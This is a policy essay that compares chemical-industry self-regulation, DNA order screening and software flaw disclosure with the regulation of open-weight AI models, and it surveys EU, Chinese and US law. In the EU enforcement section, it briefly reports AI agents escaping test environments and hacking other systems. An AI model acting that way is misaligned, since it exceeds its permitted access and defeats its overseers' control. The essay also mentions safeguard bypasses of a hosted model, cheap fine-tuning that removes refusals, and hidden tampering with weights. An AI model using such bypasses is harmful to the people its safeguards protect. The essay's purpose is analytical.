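Voluntary safety schemes in older industries have run long enough for researchers to measure some of the results. Three are similar enough to the schemes for open-weight AI to be useful comparisons: the American chemical industry's safety programme, the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and software developers' routine for reporting and fixing security flaws.

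### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Its six codes listed over 100 management practices for areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning with neighbours.

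The codes required certain activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much, and using less office paper could have been enough. Each year the company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

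King and Lenox could test this only because a separate law has required American factories to report their toxic chemical emissions every year since 1987, whether or not they belong to a voluntary scheme. They collected the 1987 to 1996 reports of 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members, and they owned about a third of the plants.

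The researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year, and compared this with what it did emit:

relative emissions = *E* − (*a* + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*s*²).

Here *E* is the plant's weighted emissions, *s* is its size, measured by number of employees, and *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ come from a regression on all plants in that branch. A positive result means the plant was dirtier than expected for its size. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more. The company improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

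Large companies, well-known companies and those that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that compared each company with itself over time, but that analysis could detect an effect only in the few companies that joined or left. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement.

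The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a typical member could have truthfully reported large reductions. But the comparison with non-members casts doubt on how much the programme contributed. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the main causes of the decline were public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

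Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that companies choose whether to join. If those that expect trouble cutting pollution join to get help, members will look worse even if the programme benefits them. They therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. Local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey, for instance, might lead the whole company to join without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. In their final version, published in 2013, they estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. An earlier draft found no average effect in most of its analyses and an increase of 7–9% in a few, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

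Membership does seem to have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies may have worked harder on accidents because an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that one company's accident did less harm to other companies after the programme began, though this could reflect a better public image as much as safer plants.

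### What outside certification added

Critics blamed the programme's weakness on self-assessment, and from 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required its members to hire independent auditors. Economists could compare how members and non-members changed after this substantial reform. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) finds no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, but accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

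The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a working system for setting and reviewing its goals, but did not limit its emissions. King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that stronger schemes combine impartial checks with campaigners or a government able to discipline members. He added that a federal report credited his research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise, but that looks optimistic given the two studies of certification.

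The American Chemistry Council says that about 1,200 plants now undergo outside audits. Its *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions per unit of output by 39% since 2017, and hazardous air pollutants by 6%. As with the reductions of the 1990s, these cuts can't be attributed to the scheme without comparable figures for non-members.

American nuclear operators have a scheme with stronger enforcement. Their industry institute inspects member plants and has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme succeeded partly because of the threat of referral to the regulator, and partly because it had few members and they faced little competition. Open-weight developers compete fiercely and have no such regulator backing their pledges.

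Responsible Care is a worrying precedent for the White House accord of September 2026, under which auditors will also examine companies' internal controls. An auditor could confirm that a company has a monitoring team and a board committee without learning whether its models have become safer. Testing what a model can do after someone fine-tunes it would be a more direct check, like measuring a chemical plant's emissions.

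Chemical plants are an imperfect comparison for open-source AI. Each plant that cuts its pollution does some good whatever its neighbours do, and a plant that performs badly one year can improve the next. Withholding a dangerous model may achieve nothing if another developer publishes a similar one, and a published model cannot be recalled. Researchers also lack compulsory yearly figures for AI companies inside and outside a pledge, so the study of the 2023 White House commitments had to rely on what signers chose to disclose.

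### Screening orders for DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it. The same service could supply someone who wants to build a virus. Scientists demonstrated the danger in 2002 by making poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private organisations began developing precautions before any official requirements existed.

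Five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and adopted a common protocol. Members compare each order with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and supply genes from regulated pathogens only to laboratories with a legitimate use for them. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. It tested a company's screening when the company joined but not afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report from an American association of bioengineers.

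The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's founding announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put the five companies' share of world capacity at about 80%. The security non-profit NTI later used that figure to estimate that about one order in five goes unscreened. This is only a rough guess because some non-members screen too and members can miss things. Market share is also a poor measure of protection, since a determined buyer needs only one careless supplier.

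*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. IFP wants more than 80% of these companies to screen orders, which is much harder than covering 80% of capacity. In its model of an attacker's choices, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% makes almost no difference, because the attacker can easily order from one that doesn't, but the benefit rises quickly once the share passes 50–60%.

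IFP thinks the last few companies that don't screen matter less, provided attackers can't tell which they are. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. For the same reason, IFP opposes publishing a list of companies that screen. The argument is reasonable, but such a secret is hard to keep when companies that screen want credit for it.

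Tests of the system have been discouraging. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other experts disputed its methods, but IFP says that several unpublished studies involving industry and governments support the general conclusion. IFP staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office, and nobody asked them questions. A fragment is usually harmless by itself, so this shows lax checking of customers more than an immediate danger. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon.

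Cost explains some of the gaps. Several free programs can check a sequence, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out, so the main expense is verifying that customers are genuine. IFP cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. Even a small cost matters when margins are thin, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) warned that a voluntary system favours companies that avoid this expense. Suppliers also pay for screening that mostly benefits the public.

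### From a voluntary protocol to a condition of funding

Many DNA companies have therefore asked governments to make screening compulsory. In June 2026 researchers, technologists and former White House officials made the same request in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Its signers included David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

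The US government partly mandated DNA screening on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) explains that anyone who spends federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, with software that a government standards institute has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

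Privately funded laboratories are exempt, so a supplier that serves only them still has little reason to pay for screening. Experts quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, add that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use, and that the standards institute may not get enough money for its new work. The next administration could also rewrite the policy. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells to American customers, with audits and test orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also moving towards compulsory screening.

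A country's rules can influence foreign suppliers if its market is large enough. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American requirements to spread screening abroad through trade more than through diplomacy. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had already bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

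A voluntary rule in American biology had become a condition of funding before. Scientists at the Asilomar conference ended the pause in recombinant DNA research by agreeing that most of the work could resume with suitable containment. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the laboratories it paid for. A few years later it withdrew some of Martin Cline's grants after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval. Companies without federal money could legally ignore the guidelines, although many said they would follow them.

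Most of these biologists depended on the same few funders, but no funder has similar power over open-weight AI. The leading developers get their money from investors and customers, so a condition on research grants would mostly affect universities and public consortia, whose models are well behind the frontier.

### Where DNA differs from model weights

In both DNA supply and open-weight AI, one careless company can supply everyone whom the careful ones refuse, and the careful ones bear a cost that their competitors avoid. But DNA is a physical product, and the supplier decides on each order separately, knowing what the customer wants and having a chance to find out who the customer is. Its records also help the police trace a suspicious buyer. A developer that publishes weights decides once for all future users and never sees what they ask the model to do. A cloud company that runs the model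 for customers is more like a DNA supplier.

IFP's case for incomplete screening also does not apply to model weights. It relies on attackers fearing that an order will lead to an investigation, but downloading an ordinary open-weight model is not suspicious.

DNA screening could make open-weight models less dangerous. Someone who uses a model to design a virus would still usually need to buy DNA to build it, and a supplier can refuse that order even if the model's developer took no precautions. Better screening therefore reduces the marginal risk of every model that is good at biology.

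Microsoft researchers found that AI protein-design tools could alter known toxins enough for gene-synthesis screening software to miss them. They followed a practice from software security: they privately warned governments and the software's makers, helped develop a fix, and then published their findings in October 2025. By then the updated software caught about 97% of the altered sequences that seemed most likely to work.

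### How programmers disclose a flaw

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling a program's maintainers about a security flaw privately, so that they can fix it before attackers learn of it.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder privately gives the maintainer enough detail to reproduce the flaw | Nobody answers |
| Confirm | The maintainer checks the flaw and judges how serious it is | The maintainer disputes it or has no time |
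| Repair | The maintainer writes and tests a patch, and warns others who distribute the same code | Somebody leaks the news |
| Publish | The maintainer releases the patch with a public notice and a standard reference number | Attackers study the patch to find the flaw |
| Install | Users update their copies | They don't |

The finder usually sets a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives maintainers 90 days. If they release a patch in time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can update. If they don't, it publishes anyway. Between 2019 and 2021 the team reported 376 flaws under its 90-day rule, and maintainers fixed 351, or 93%. Most of the flaws were in products from Microsoft, Apple and Google, which can afford large security teams, so the figure is weak evidence about small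 projects.

The scheme involves no court, but it has a penalty that Responsible Care lacked. If a company ignores a report, its customers and attackers will learn about the flaw on a date the company knows in advance. The person who discloses the flaw is an outsider who gains nothing by sparing the company.

A patch protects only those who install it. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, released a patch for a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax failed to install it on one of its systems, and about two months later attackers broke in and took the personal data of some 147 million people. Equifax had every reason to want the patch, but some users may prefer the faulty version, and neither a software warning nor a flaw report for an AI model stops them from using it.

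Even honest users may hesitate to replace a model. A software patch usually changes only a few lines, but developers often repair a model by training it further, which can alter its answers on unrelated subjects. A company that has tested the old version may reasonably keep it. A publication deadline would still push an open-weight developer to correct its next release, but it would protect far fewer people than a deadline for Apple does.

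### The xz backdoor

Much of the world's software depends on code that volunteers maintain. The Open Source Security Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in 2020 with support from large technology companies, tries to help these volunteers but cannot require them to accept its help. It publishes guides to handling reports of security flaws and a tool called Scorecard that automatically rates a project's security practices. Its Sigstore project lets developers sign their releases so that users can detect tampering. Another project, Alpha-Omega, pays for security work on important programs.

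An attack in 2024 showed how much could depend on one tired volunteer. Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following year other accounts, probably invented for the purpose, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to find help. He replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned his poor mental health. Jia Tan gradually gained the authority to publish new versions.

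The versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key take control of a computer through SSH, the program that administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that businesses use. Maintainers of the affected systems quickly went back to older releases of xz. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

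Freund found the attack because he was curious about a delay, and he could investigate because the software was open. No audit, rating or reporting scheme had caught it. His discovery is a fair argument for openness, though he might have missed a slightly faster backdoor. In April 2024 the foundation and a similar group for JavaScript projects warned maintainers about other suspicious attempts to take over projects.

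Many popular variants of open-weight models also depend on one or two unpaid people, who might welcome a stranger's help. A malicious change to a model would be harder to find. Jia Tan hid part of the attack in the packages that users downloaded, so carefully comparing them with the public code could have exposed it. After Freund reported the problem, other programmers could read the code and work out what it did. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and because few developers release their full training data, outsiders usually cannot rebuild a model to check that it matches.

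The foundation has extended signing to AI models, so a user can check that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released. This would reveal changes made by a hosting site or a stranger after the file's release, but it would not have revealed Jia Tan's changes to xz, because he was an authorised publisher and signed the releases himself.

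## What law can and cannot enforce against open-weight developers

A government can stop a dangerous release if it has authority over the developer and acts before the weights are public, whereas a signature only identifies who published the model. The European Union, China and California now have rules that cover some open-weight models. By early December 2026 there was no widely reported case of a government using these rules to block or punish an open-weight release, so their strength in practice is still unclear.

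### Europe's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It applies to any developer that offers one in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025 these developers have had to write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the data summary.

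To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and a description of the model's architecture, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that limit a model to research or cap the number of users. The MIT and Apache licences meet these conditions, but Meta's Llama licence doesn't, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use it.

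A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could do. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

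*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ and puts it over the line. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the Llama model on most benchmarks.

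A developer can therefore lead the open-weight field without triggering the presumption. The Commission can still designate the developer's model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but officials first have to notice the model and justify the designation.

Downstream modifiers mostly escape these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, as did even the heavy attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The threshold spares thousands of harmless hobbyists from paperwork, but it also leaves nobody with these duties for the altered versions that cause much of the trouble. The original developer can only consider likely alterations when it assesses its own model.

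### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues explain that developers can hardly monitor a model that other people run, so the Code encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

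The signers in August 2025 included Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Cohere, all of which have published some weights. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the leading Chinese open-weight developers had signed.

Refusing to sign matters less here than it did for the White House commitments, because Meta and DeepSeek still have to obey the Act if they offer models in the EU, and must show some other way that they comply.

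### What the Commission can do about a download

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

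The Commission's first enforcement targets will probably not be open-weight releases. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI has published open-weight models, but the planned investigation does not concern those. It is too early to conclude much from this, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

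An order to recall an open-weight model would affect only the developer's own copy. An Italian privacy order against DeepSeek had a similar limit. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the weights of its R1 model, and those who ran it on their own machines sent DeepSeek no data, so the order gave them no reason to stop.

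The effect of a fine depends on what a company has to lose in Europe. Mistral is based there and Alibaba sells cloud services there, so a fine could hurt both. A small Chinese laboratory with no European office or customers could probably ignore a penalty. A developer can also exclude Europe in its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 doesn't allow people or companies based in the EU to use models that handle images as well as text, although a licence can't stop anyone from copying the files.

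### Beijing's talks and proposals

China's government has more power over open-weight models than any other government, because most of the leading developers are Chinese. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that the government could stop a release whenever it chose, by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. China has regulated generative AI services since 2023, but Özcan and colleagues found that those rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with dangerous abilities.

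In June and early July 2026 China's commerce ministry met privately with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, describes talks that covered both closed and open models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund start-ups. Any limits might apply only to future models.

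These talks were largely about keeping valuable technology from foreign countries. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes the aim as preventing the West from acquiring China's advanced technology and star start-ups. Officials also had safety concerns, fearing that Anthropic's Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China. Stopping Chinese companies from publishing weights would do little to prevent that.

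Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting releases by risk. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a roundtable that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers file a notice before publishing basic technology, undergo a security assessment before publishing frontier technology, and generally not publish technology central to national security.

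Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Taken literally, the second condition would probably cover every strong coding model, including GLM-5.2. By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to the public.

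Beijing has reasons to hesitate before restricting open release. American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, and open release lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a model whose weights are public. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights adds little risk because few people have enough computing power to use the largest models on a scale that would threaten China. That argument is only partly convincing, because one rented server may be enough to attack a small company. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, since the state already monitors the domestic internet closely, but he thinks models' growing ability to hack Chinese systems could lead to one.

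### The October export rules

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, explains that the rules depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The draft would therefore treat a powerful model differently depending on how the company offers it.

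| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a restricted model through a website or app | Outside the controls |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines | Export licence required |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence available, usually with almost immediate approval |
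| Exports a model trained on what the state classes as "core data" | Banned |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

According to Stan, a large model would count as restricted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, if it had more than two trillion parameters, or if it was among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold, but its weights are already public and so outside the controls. The draft does not identify which rankings would determine the top ten, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

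This is much less restrictive of open release than Chen's proposal, which would have required a frontier developer to undergo a security assessment. The ministry describes an automatic licence for open-sourcing. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's downloadable GLM-5.3 came out at about the same time as the draft.

The strictest entries concern hacking. The draft would ban the export of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict technology for using AI to find software flaws. It is unclear how officials would apply these rules to a general model that is good at both. The ministry says that most entries have specific technical limits and that products made with a listed technology are not covered. That suggests a focus on specialised tools, but a government worried about a particular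 model could probably read the entries more broadly.

One part of the policy, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register before they export a listed technology, but they decide for themselves whether the requirement applies to them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gives 15 November as the deadline for public comments on the draft.

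DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. According to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), MiniMax's registration covers some of its recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad. Registration is a filing and doesn't establish that a model is safe, though headlines described it as clearance. It gives officials a record of what companies plan to release and an easy way to add conditions later. Belfield's proposal for voluntary advance notice had a similar purpose, but Chinese law requires registration, and only the state is sure to receive the information.

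Export law is also poorly suited to safety, because it concerns where technology goes rather than how people use it. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks Beijing prefers to keep research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. Such a policy could reduce, only as a side effect, the number of dangerous models that people outside China can download.

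### American state laws

The strongest American rules in force are in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model before or at release, including how they assessed catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

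SB 53 applies to open weights because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. It does not specify in detail what a safety framework must contain, nor does it forbid the release of a dangerous model. Its most useful effect is probably to make a company's own promises enforceable. Meta broke no law when it released open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its framework. A company covered by SB 53 would now risk a penalty for releasing a frontier model without reporting its assessment.

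New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws apply only above size thresholds. This protects start-ups and universities, but a developer that trains efficiently may publish a highly capable model without coming under the law. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about a thirtieth of the computing power in California's threshold, though newer models have used more.

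California's AI Transparency Act, a separate law on marking synthetic images, video and sound, shows how a duty designed for hosted services can fail for downloaded models. A large provider that licenses its system must require licensees to preserve the system's ability to add hidden marks, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. Revocation would worry a company that depends on the licence, but would have little effect on an anonymous person who has already downloaded an image model. A 2025 amendment is more promising because it applies to sites that host models for download, and a regulator can find a large hosting site much more easily than its users. From January 2027, it forbids these sites from knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks.

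Other laws punish what people do with a model. The federal Take It Down Act (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law can be enforced even if nobody can tell which model made the image. But the police have to find the person who posted it, and the victim has usually been harmed before anyone can act.

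### What Congress might do

No federal law requires developers to test open-weight models before release. Export law is a poor substitute because it generally does not cover published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not apply to published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the federal government has no legal tool for controlling model weights.

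The US government could restrict American companies' dealings with a foreign developer, as it did in 2024 when it banned Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software in the United States. But a downloaded model keeps working without updates from its developer, whereas antivirus software soon becomes useless without them. A ban on Americans publishing model weights might face a constitutional challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech, though it later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place. Nobody knows whether judges would treat weights, which no human can read, the same way.

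Three proposals would give the government clearer powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let officials block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Main difference | What it could mean for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator could still block a dangerous release |
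| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | A decision while the developer still controls every copy |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could see the model early, but courts might struggle to assign blame for altered copies |

Advance approval suits open weights best. Liability comes after release and is harder to apply. If a stranger fine-tunes a published model and it is then used to attack a hospital's network, a court would have to decide whether the developer, the modifier or the user was at fault, and the developer has no logs to show what happened. Still, the prospect of paying damages could make a company more careful before it publishes a model. Mandatory insurance would help with small developers, which might otherwise go bankrupt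 without compensating anyone.

A US approval requirement would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model in China, but Congress could restrict who uses it. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of such models, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

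A government can enforce a condition in its own contracts fairly easily, and the rule would reduce the danger of hidden faults in important systems. It would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals can use the models without a federal contract. The recommendation also measures a model's risk by its country of origin. A small Qwen model that sorts invoices on an offline computer is much less dangerous than a powerful American model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

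### What happened in June 2026

Both sides often cite the American order against Anthropic in June, partly because GLM-5.2 appeared at almost the same time. The Commerce Department imposed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, days after their release. The controls followed a report from Amazon that researchers had got past Mythos 5's safeguards, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026).

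Accounts of GLM-5.2 date its release to either 13 or 16 June. CAISI, which downloaded and tested the weights, gives 16 June for the open-weight release. The earlier date may refer to a launch on Z.ai's own service. The model appeared either one or four days after the American order. Such models take months to train, so the order can't have caused Z.ai to build it, and there is no good evidence that the order changed the launch date. The weights were available for roughly the last two weeks of the 18 days when the public could not use Fable 5.

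The government acted against Anthropic because people could bypass a model's safeguards, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A government that uses whatever powers are available will tend to be strictest with hosted models, because they are the easiest to control.

The order may still have achieved something. RANE described GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, but in the government tests it was well behind the strongest American models at attacking networks. Someone forced to use GLM-5.2 instead of Mythos was probably less dangerous. The restriction also gave Anthropic a reason to improve its product. The Straits Times reported that the government lifted the controls on Fable after the company added new safeguards, while Mythos remained available only to some trusted American organisations.

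The case shows that controls on a hosted service can take effect within days. It cannot show that attackers or customers switched from Anthropic to Z.ai. That would require records of what they used before, during and after the restriction, and GLM-5.2 would have attracted users anyway because it was cheap and new. The case also doesn't prove that governments can't regulate open weights, since the American government did not try.

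### Does restriction just move the risk?

The 32 companies and industry groups that signed the July letter opposed bans and premature restrictions on open weights. They reasonably objected to rules that treat all open models alike, but a law could require a few tests for the most capable models and exempt the other three million on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2025 interview that the distinction between open and closed models was a red herring and that what matters is a model's capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, though not for a general pause. Blocking a training run would be especially effective for open weights because there would be no file to leak or publish. It would also be a drastic step based on a forecast, since nobody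 can measure a model's abilities before it has them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let established companies use regulation to protect themselves. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if cheap open ones disappeared, but that does not make the proposal wrong.

Mark MacCarthy's plan for a mandatory review, enforced through hosting sites and cloud companies, would make it harder for Americans to use a banned Chinese model, especially one too large to run at home. A foreign attacker could still download it elsewhere and use it against American targets.

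Some argue that restriction displaces risk, because if one country blocks its developers from publishing models, users may turn to models from another country, which may have weaker safeguards. The restriction then protects the public only to the extent that the blocked model was more capable than the best one still available.

At the end of 2026 this argument was strong against a law that bound only American developers. An American ban on Amazon's Ergo would have denied an attacker little, because Moonshot's more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available. By the same reasoning, a Chinese rule could be valuable. If Beijing had stopped Moonshot from publishing the original Kimi K3 in July, people looking for an open-weight model to attack networks would have had to use the weaker GLM-5.2.

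Displacement is also seldom complete. Only a fraction of the models of real people that Civitai banned turned up on Hugging Face. The share would probably be higher for text models, since one general model serves many purposes and users can switch more easily. A rule can still help even if a determined minority evades it, particularly when most abuse comes from people who use whatever is easiest to find.

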